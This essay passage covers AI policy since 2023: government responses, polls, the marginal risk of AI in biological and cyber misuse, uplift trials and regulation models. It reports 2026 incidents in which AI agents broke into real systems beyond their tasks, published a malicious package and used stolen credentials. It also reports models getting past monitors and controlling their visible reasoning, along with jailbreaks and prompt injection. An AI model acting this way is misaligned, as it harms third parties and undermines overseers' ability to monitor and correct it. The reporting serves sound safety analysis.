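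The Chinese government issued measures specifically for generative AI in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. This timing is the main evidence that the government was reacting to the new chatbots, but chatbots were also an obvious next subject for regulators whose earlier rules already covered synthetic media.

Britain and the United States are the best cases for the common account, because neither government was close to a general law on AI in 2022. But ChatGPT's popularity, GPT-4's abilities and the experts' warnings all came within a few months of each other, so the order of events cannot show how much each contributed. In the first open letter, published just after GPT-4 came out, the signatories proposed a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

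Documents from the time offer only limited evidence that ChatGPT prompted governments' concern. Neither the White House's account of its May meeting nor the British joint statement mentions ChatGPT, but both record discussions of risk with the people who built such systems. Sunak's June speech is stronger evidence because he cited warnings from AI's pioneers as a reason for leading on safety. The link to ChatGPT comes from participants. Clark's description of his tutorials is especially useful because he offered much the same service before and after ChatGPT's release, but more legislators came afterwards. However, he has an interest in the story, as the founder of a company that wanted to be heard in Washington.

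This evidence suggests that ChatGPT drew governments' attention to AI, and that researchers and executives focused that attention on the risk of catastrophe. Warnings alone had not been enough, because governments had heard Hawking's and Bostrom's years before and done little. Without such warnings, many officials would probably have responded to a popular chatbot by thinking first of the rules they already enforced. Italy's data protection authority, for example, treated ChatGPT as a privacy problem when it acted on 30 March, before Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement.

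### Other explanations for why governments acted

Governments also had reasons to act that had little to do with fear of AI. Competition with China explains the American chip controls and some of Britain's wish for its own models. It does not explain safety rules very well, because people usually cited China as a reason to avoid them. American technology companies warned legislators that regulation might let China pull ahead. Sunak invited China to his summit over the objections of hawks in his own party because he thought an agreement without China would mean much less. A government concerned only with competition would have had little reason to ask a rival to help limit AI's dangers.

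Lobbying explains the form of government action better than it explains legislators' interest in AI. Microsoft and Google together had 169 lobbyists in the first half of 2023, many of whom discussed AI legislation with Congress or the White House. OpenAI registered its first three. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that after the May meeting at the White House, officials asked the four companies to draft safety promises for their own systems, then sent Microsoft's proposal back and asked for more. Smith called the method "brilliant". The companies had good reason to like it, since they wrote the first draft and no law resulted. But much of the lobbying responded to an interest that legislators already had, as the low attendance at Clark's early tutorials shows, and the companies could not have created that interest simply by hiring more lobbyists.

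Some opponents of regulation blame the fear of AI on donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. Some of its members consider AI among the greatest dangers to humanity. Fortune (2025) examined this charge, which the investor David Sacks made while advising President Trump on AI. A critic in the article identified Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as by far the largest donor. Its spokesperson replied that the organisation believed in scientific progress and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of AI's risks. Donors can pay for research, campaigns and open letters, but their influence explains less convincingly why the heads of three competing AI companies would sign a statement about extinction.

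Diplomatic standing was almost certainly one of Britain's motives. After leaving the EU, the country had less influence over technology rules, and it could not match American or Chinese spending on models. It could, however, organise an international meeting quickly and cheaply. The joint statement of 24 May already describes the UK as "well placed to lead the international discussion". In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill, of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, called the invitation to world leaders "a big play" by the prime minister and counted the high-profile guests among his successes. This motive helps to explain why Sunak chose a summit over a bill. But summits on many other subjects could have served the same purpose, and the warnings help to explain why he picked AI safety in the summer of 2023. EU leaders had similar ambitions and promoted their 2021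 draft as a global model.

Many politicians also regretted how slowly they had responded to social media. At Altman's hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and had an obligation to do better with AI. India's technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, blamed a worldwide wave of disinformation on weak rules for American platforms, and complained that most of the affected countries had no say in setting the policies. This regret could make legislators willing to act before the evidence was complete. On its own, it would have led them to focus on disinformation and protecting children, and would probably not have led them to test whether AI could help people with biological weapons.

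### Public opinion in 2023 and 2026

Americans became more concerned about AI during the same period. The Pew Research Center regularly asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The August survey took place after the open letters and the meetings in Washington and London, so it cannot show whether politicians were following the public or both were reacting to the same news.

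In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety cited another poll in a press release, in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. The release omits the wording of the question and the size of the sample, which both matter a good deal. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (November 2026), Roser compared five surveys to see how much the wording affects the answers. He used only probability samples, in which pollsters choose people at random, and left out online panels that anyone can join. Open panels can be very misleading. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the question to a random sample, only 3% did.

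| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect AI to do more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% positive, with a middle answer available |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | More negative than positive |
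| Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post* | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

All five pollsters found more negative than positive views. The size of the gap depends heavily on which answers a poll offers, because many people choose a middle option when there is one, as 37% did in the Pew survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also polled 1,330 adults in February and March, and 42% gave a negative answer, 17% a positive one and 32% an equal mixture.

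The trend in concern is perhaps more surprising than its level. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, up from 50% in June 2025. The proportion was also 52% in August 2023, though AI has become far more capable and widely used since then. In 2021 about two people were concerned for every one who was excited, and Roser puts the ratio now at more than five to one. The 2021 figure is a slightly less reliable comparison because Pew's question that year referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition.

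Fear of extreme outcomes is widespread too. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Some 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That seems right, but people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely, and they tend to express more concern about a danger when asked about it than they would volunteer. The combined 73% also doesn't show a rise from the 61% in 2023, because the questions were different.

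Two polls found that nearly two-thirds of American adults think AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, carried out on 24–28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said too fast, 19% about right and 2% too slow. Another 16% were not sure, which probably explains why Pew's figures for the last two answers are lower than AP-NORC's.

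Many Americans also want more government action. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI, while 21% said it had gone too far. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

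Such majorities can have less influence on policy than they seem to. Respondents can say that something is very important without voting on it, and Gill doubted that British voters would even notice Sunak's success at the summit. Americans now express strong support for slower development and human control, but President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Only 31% of adults approve of his handling of AI, but dissatisfied voters have no obvious alternative, since 39% trust neither party to do a good job on the issue.

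## How much danger AI adds to what people could already do

Someone planning an attack with a pathogen or a computer virus can already use search engines, textbooks and accomplices. Dangerous information from a chatbot makes the public less safe only if it leads to an attack that would otherwise have failed, done less damage or never begun. Researchers call the added danger marginal risk, which is the expected harm with an AI system minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Opinion polls and open letters do not show how large this added danger is.

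### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose people attempt some kind of attack 200 times a year and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.2 a year. If a new chatbot raises the success rate to 1.5 in a thousand, the expected number rises to 0.3. The marginal risk is the difference, 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one more per decade. If each successful attack killed 5,000 people on average, the chatbot would add 500 expected deaths a year, even though about three years in four would pass without a successful attack.

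Expected harm is N × p × H, where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that each succeeds, and H is the average harm from a success. AI can change any of the three. If the chatbot left the success rate at 1.0 per thousand but led twice as many people to try, there would be 0.4 expected successes a year, more than in the first case. Marginal risk can also be negative, because AI might help scientists develop vaccines or help software companies repair flaws before attackers find them.

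Nobody could detect a change this small by counting attacks. Over ten years, one would expect two successful attacks without the chatbot and three with it, but about a third of decades without it would have three or more by chance. Researchers therefore set harmless tasks that resemble parts of an attack and compare how well people do with and without AI. These experiments estimate the change in p, but not how many people will attempt an attack or how many victims there will be.

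The result also depends on what "without AI" means. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper on models that anyone can download, lists existing technologies and closed models among the possible baselines. It recommends that analysts describe existing risks and defences before claiming that a model adds to the danger. Suppose that five successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous model. Each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the fifth model would leave the success rate about 60% higher than at the start. A company deciding whether to release a model might reasonably consider only the risk that model adds, but a government responsible for public safety has to consider the total.

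### What officials had in 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students who were not scientists investigated whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens, identified detailed protocols and ways to troubleshoot them, and recommended outside services for anyone who lacked the skills. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pathogens capable of causing a pandemic "widely accessible" once scientists had credibly identified them.

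The exercise was too limited to support that conclusion. No second group of students attempted the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not measure how much risk the chatbots added. It also did not test whether the students could have followed the advice. It did show that the chatbots' refusals were a weak obstacle, even for beginners.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), published the same month, leaves open whether the models of the time taught dangerous subjects better than search engines did, but it gives good reasons to expect that they or their successors might. A language model can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and mention things the user did not know to ask about. The paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. One hypothesis is that its lead scientist, who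 had a doctorate in virology, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces.

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that AI tools could already supply some of the missing knowledge for a biological attack, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of it within two to three years. In October, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the British government published several papers on the risks of advanced AI, one of which concluded that until 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. Officials had to decide how far to trust these expert forecasts without a controlled comparison of what people could do with and without AI.

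### Experiments on planning an attack

Two controlled comparisons appeared in January 2024, about three months after President Biden signed his executive order. RAND, an American research institute, published one of them, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The researchers recruited 15 groups of three people to play the attackers, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Each group planned a biological attack in one of four scenarios and could use the internet. In each scenario, one group also had a chatbot and another had a different one.

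RAND concluded that the existing language models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, because the participants only wrote plans. The study was also small, with one group for each chatbot in each scenario, so a single talented participant could make more difference than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledged that their method was sensitive to who was in each group.

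OpenAI tested its own model, GPT-4, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. VentureBeat reports that participants in each group were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. They answered questions about every stage of creating a biological threat, and trained graders marked the answers for accuracy, completeness and other qualities. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Each group had only about 25 people with GPT-4 and 25 without it, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. OpenAI acknowledged the lack of statistical power, according to Maginative's *Does ChatGPT Make Developing Bioweapons Easier?*

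Neither result showed that the models were safe. Both studies examined planning, which may not be the hardest part. In the invented example, the one-in-a-thousand success rate might combine a one-in-two chance of making a workable plan with a one-in-500 chance of carrying it out. Even a perfect planning assistant could then only double the success rate. An AI system that taught practical skills could raise it much further, but researchers have to test people in a laboratory to find out whether a model can do this.

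### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, run between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups: 77 used AI as well as the internet, and 76 used the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

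Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no scientific instruction. Their five tasks together resembled the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the main measure of success was completing the central three. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

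| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but its members got further through the work, with a larger share of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. They also successfully grew cells about six days earlier on average.

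Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In the invented example, this ratio would mean about 0.08 more successful attacks a year, with an interval from 0.05 fewer to 0.32 more. The best guess is therefore a modest increase in danger, but the data are compatible with a slight decrease or an increase of more than 150%.

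The trial was less informative than a trial of its size might be. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. In a survey, specialists and skilled forecasters had also overestimated the novices, predicting success rates of 12% and 27%. This is a reason for caution about expert forecasts like those of 2023, which depend on similar judgements about what beginners can do with help.

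The participants' records suggest why AI helped so little. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task, and a novice may not recognise such a mistake. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better for teaching manual skills. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to rate AI's help lower, while the people without AI became more convinced it would have helped them.

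A real attacker would face difficulties that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks together. But models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They consulted it on the design, but it had no authority over it. The trial is still the best public evidence on practical skills in biology. The few earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, either were short or had no more than ten participants.

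### What models can do in biology and hacking

Tests of the models show much faster progress than the experiments on people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on two years of research on more than 30 systems. According to techUK, a British trade association, the institute found that models knew far more about chemistry and biology than someone with a PhD. It also found that they were becoming more useful for parts of biological design when given search and other software.

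A model's score on such a test is an upper limit on what it can teach, and novices may learn far less. The models in the laboratory trial had also done well on tests of biological knowledge. Safeguards reduce the danger further. The UK government reported that the institute's testers once found a general way around a model's safety rules in minutes, but needed several hours with a later generation of models. They still found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

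In hacking, a model's own ability is a better guide to the danger. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by running programs and using websites, can do all the work on a computer without a person's manual skill, so an unskilled user can succeed about as often as the agent does. UK AISI has found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months. A skilled criminal might gain less on any one attack but could run many more of them, which raises N in the formula rather than p.

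### Agents that broke into real systems

In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that their developers had not asked them to attack. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

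Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, versions of the company's model Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a simulated machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Anthropic had turned off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

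The model that went furthest, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public registry. It had first tried to get a phone number for an email account, failed, and found a provider that did not require one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that was scanning packages for malware, and Claude used the company's credentials to get further into its systems.

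In July, Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a fault in the model's own behaviour. It changed its assessment in September after a longer investigation. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, altering the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic was cautious about the improvement because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

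UK AISI had a similar incident in its own tests, though its testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute found no resulting real-world harm. Both accounts can be true if the actions reached people without doing measurable damage. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

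The Australian case began with a research task rather than a hacking exercise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual public safeguards, was asked to research medical spending. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an address for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that email.

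| Agent | What it did | Known effects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published a malicious software package | 15 systems ran it, and the agent entered one company's systems |
| Unreleased Claude model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | Unauthorised access, until the model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
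| Claude Mythos 5, in nine UK AISI runs | Acted beyond the scope of the exercise | Real people and organisations affected, no resulting harm found |
| OpenAI research agent | Broke into the Medicare statistics portal | Read non-public files, with no evidence of access to personal information |

Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company had not disclosed another incident, in which its agents took over a German-language coding site and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI said the case was similar to ones it had already shared.

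### How far one can generalise from the incidents

These incidents prove that agents can enter real systems without anyone intending it, but they do not show how often this happens. Six runs out of 141,006 is about four in 100,000, while nine out of 43 is 21%. The rates differ about 5,000-fold because the models, tasks and internet access differed, and neither applies to ordinary use of a public chatbot.

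The known cases are also probably an undercount. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Its first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found in August. It then scanned about 481 million records of tests, training and other activity and found no further cases of similar severity. That result is reassuring about Anthropic's own records, but it doesn't show whether other developers have had similar incidents.

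The measured harm was small. Nobody is known to have died or lost an essential service, and Anthropic's models got in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in both companies' incidents the models seemed to be trying to complete their assigned tests rather than pursuing their own goals. Five or even fifty minor break-ins cannot establish the probability of a catastrophe, which would require access to a much more important system and a failure of its other protections. But the lack of serious harm is only weak evidence of safety, because Mythos 5 got into the security company without having selected it as a target, and the consequences depended on which computers happened to install the package.

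The biology experiments concern misuse, where a person already wants to cause harm and AI may improve the chance of success. In the Medicare breach, the OpenAI agent's task was to research medical spending, so without the agent there would presumably have been no attack. All the harm from such an incident is therefore marginal risk, however skilled human hackers already are. Anthropic thinks its own models are unlikely to conduct a cyberattack unless told to. The OpenAI agent broke in without such an instruction, although it too lacked the safeguards of a public product.

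### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers can limit the harm from an agent by watching what it does. They commonly use a second AI model as a monitor, which reads the agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. If the monitor detects something dangerous, it can block the action or alert a person. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

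On 2 December 2026, UK AISI reported that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. In tests before models' release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) presents the same results for a wider audience. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what the reasoning shows when testers ask them to. When testers told them to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning.

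*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, includes 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and took steps to avoid detection. None of these agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This finding is less reassuring than it seems because the catalogue can include only discovered incidents and would omit an agent that successfully hid its actions.

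Readable reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. The monitors that review an agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

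The December test findings do not show that harmful behaviour has become more common, but they suggest that developers may take longer to notice it. Some have already been slow. OpenAI took almost two months to document the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

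## Regulating uses of AI or regulating the models

AI developers have sometimes been slow to notice harm done by their own agents, so governments have to decide who should be responsible for preventing it. Use-based regulation places duties on whoever applies an AI system in a particular setting, such as hiring or medicine, according to what can go wrong there. Model-based regulation places duties on a model's developer before anyone knows what people will use the model for, so those duties depend on what it could do.

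Britain has favoured use-based rules since 2018, an approach that Ritchie and colleagues describe as governing AI "at point of use". A single law can regulate both uses and models. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk uses, but *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that it also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

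### One chatbot and three users

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose chatbot. A hospital uses it to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, a bank uses it to assess loan applications, and a criminal uses it to look for a way into the hospital's computers.

| User | Under use-based regulation | Under model-based regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Must show that the tool works on its own patients | Has no new duty, and relies on the developer's tests |
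| Bank | Must show that its decisions are accurate and do not discriminate | Has no new duty, and relies on the developer's tests |
| Criminal | Ignores any duty, and is already breaking the law | Faces whatever safeguards the developer had to add |

Hospitals are a good case for use-based rules, because the danger depends on patients, records and staff that the developer knows little about. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a sepsis tool from the health software company Epic. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy probably came from doctors who suspected an infection.

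A bank's supervisor can inspect its lending decisions and punish it for unfair ones. But if the unfairness comes from the underlying model, every bank using that model has to discover the fault separately. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to govern AI applications through existing law in each industry, but asks how anyone would distinguish a problem with the model from a mistake by the company using it. A bank that has to prove its system is fair needs information from the developer, so even rules on how AI is used tend to create some work for developers.

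Rules on how AI is used do very little to stop criminals, because someone willing to break into a hospital's computers will also ignore a requirement to assess risks. But a model's developer knows the model and will probably obey a regulator.

### The case for rules on developers

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and his co-authors, argues that rules for particular sectors are valuable but would probably miss some of the most severe risks. One can set out its reasoning as four premises:

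1. A new foundation model may have dangerous capabilities that its developer neither expects nor detects.
2. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent people from causing harm with it.
3. A model's capabilities soon spread to people whom regulators cannot control.
4. Rules for users in particular sectors would reach these people too late or not at all.

The paper concludes that governments should place some duties on developers, beginning before they release a model. This also assumes that developers can reduce the danger. The premise about safeguards makes that less certain, because a duty to prevent misuse achieves little if developers can't prevent it. However, a developer with imperfect safeguards can still test a model, protect it from theft, limit access to it or decide not to release it.

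Anderljung and his co-authors propose three building blocks for regulation: safety standards, enforcement and visibility for regulators. AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives would help write the standards and keep revising them. Under an initial set of standards, developers would assess a model's dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, and base the decision to release it on the results. After release, they would run lighter assessments, perhaps every three months. Regulators would rely on disclosure, audits and whistleblowers to learn what developers were doing.

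The paper considers enforcement through voluntary certification, an authority that can fine developers, and licences to release or even train a model. Drug companies already need permission to sell a medicine. Licences for development are less common, but the paper gives two American precedents. People who build experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and most laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. Anderljung and his co-authors thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023.

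Standards are hard to write when nobody is sure which precautions work. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and adding specific rules as regulators learn more. Principles adapt better to new models, but they leave developers less sure what they must do and cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions. They acknowledge that anyone who rejects their assumptions might prefer more specific rules.

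### Do dangerous abilities appear without warning?

A language model's error at predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power, parameters and data, so they can forecast that error quite well for a new model. Its performance on particular tasks is less predictable. *Frontier AI Regulation* reports that larger language models improved abruptly at unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi and modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). Researchers call such abilities emergent.

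The paper also describes an objection by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who argued in 2023 that emergence may be a "mirage" produced by how researchers score answers. Suppose, for example, a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole number right is q¹⁰.

| Chance that each digit is right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
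|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the whole number is right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

When a model improves steadily, researchers who count correct digits see that steady progress, but those who accept only completely correct numbers see almost no ability at first and then a rapid rise.

Anderljung and his co-authors reply that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. They add that a smooth measure helps with forecasting only if researchers know in advance which one to choose. For example, researchers could score a wrong answer in mathematics by its distance from the correct number or by the number of mistaken steps, and the two methods might produce different forecasts.

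The reply about forecasting matters more for regulation. The case for testing models before release requires only that developers cannot predict when models will become capable of a dangerous task, whether or not anything changes suddenly inside them. If researchers learned to forecast this reliably, the premise would be much weaker. The paper recommends investing in that research.

People have also discovered abilities in finished models. Users found that they could improve a model's answers by telling it to reason step by step. Developers can connect an existing model to a search engine or other software, which lets it do more without changing its weights. A test before release may therefore underestimate what people will later do with the model.

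In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the UK AI Security Institute began testing in 2023, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). These jumps show that a regulator who relied on the previous trend could be badly wrong about the next model, though they do not prove that the developers were surprised.

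The unpredictability of AI models is a reason to test them, but it also makes a passed test weaker evidence that a model is safe. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that nobody can test a foundation model on every task it might perform. A regulator who licenses models because they pass tests will therefore sometimes approve an unsafe one.

### Does safety depend on the model or the setting?

Users have repeatedly found wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past a model's refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in material a model will read. For example, text in an email might lead an AI assistant to send its owner's data to a stranger. As of mid-2023, Anderljung and his co-authors considered reliable control of powerful models a largely unsolved technical problem.

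Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such safeguards are brittle, and they argue that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream, where an attack would do its damage, rather than in the model. A hospital can repair its software and keep backups, for example, and a bank can confirm large transfers by telephone. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that an AI system can be judged safe or unsafe only in a specific context, which a criminal can keep from the model. They compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

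*Frontier AI Regulation* had already made the same point about context. Its example is copywriting, which can help a company write to its staff but can also help propagandists spread disinformation. The disagreement is about what follows from this. Cullen O'Keefe, one of Anderljung's co-authors, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He argued that some precautions make sense at the model level and others in the system or setting where people use the model, and that ruling out either is a mistake.

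O'Keefe's position is more convincing, although the right balance depends on the danger. Few people have an innocent reason to ask a chatbot for detailed help making a pathogen more contagious, so a model that refuses all such requests does little harm. In computer security, however, attackers and defenders often need the same help. Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

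Governments may still have reason to regulate developers even if safety is not a property of a model. The developer of a closed model usually runs the service through which people use it, so it can monitor requests, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. None of these precautions requires changing the model.

The break-ins of 2026 are a difficult case for regulation that covers only the uses of AI. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the models were still in research and testing and not yet public. No hospital or bank had chosen to use them, so rules for such users would have had no effect. In 2023, Anderljung and his co-authors had already argued that governments might need to license development as well as release, partly because companies test and use models internally first.

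Lorica is cautious about new regulation but supports concrete security requirements for training. He cites a September 2026 incident in which an internal OpenAI model exploited a misconfigured network to gain limited internet access, and the company paused some training while it improved its safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject that month in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, offering their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Better downstream defences, such as stronger passwords, would have helped some of the victims.

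### How quickly capabilities spread

Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less. Many more people can therefore misuse a model than could build one, if they have access to it. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives five examples of how quickly earlier capabilities spread.

| Original model | What followed | Time | How it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
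| StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces | Fake social media accounts used its pictures | Immediate availability | Nvidia published the model |
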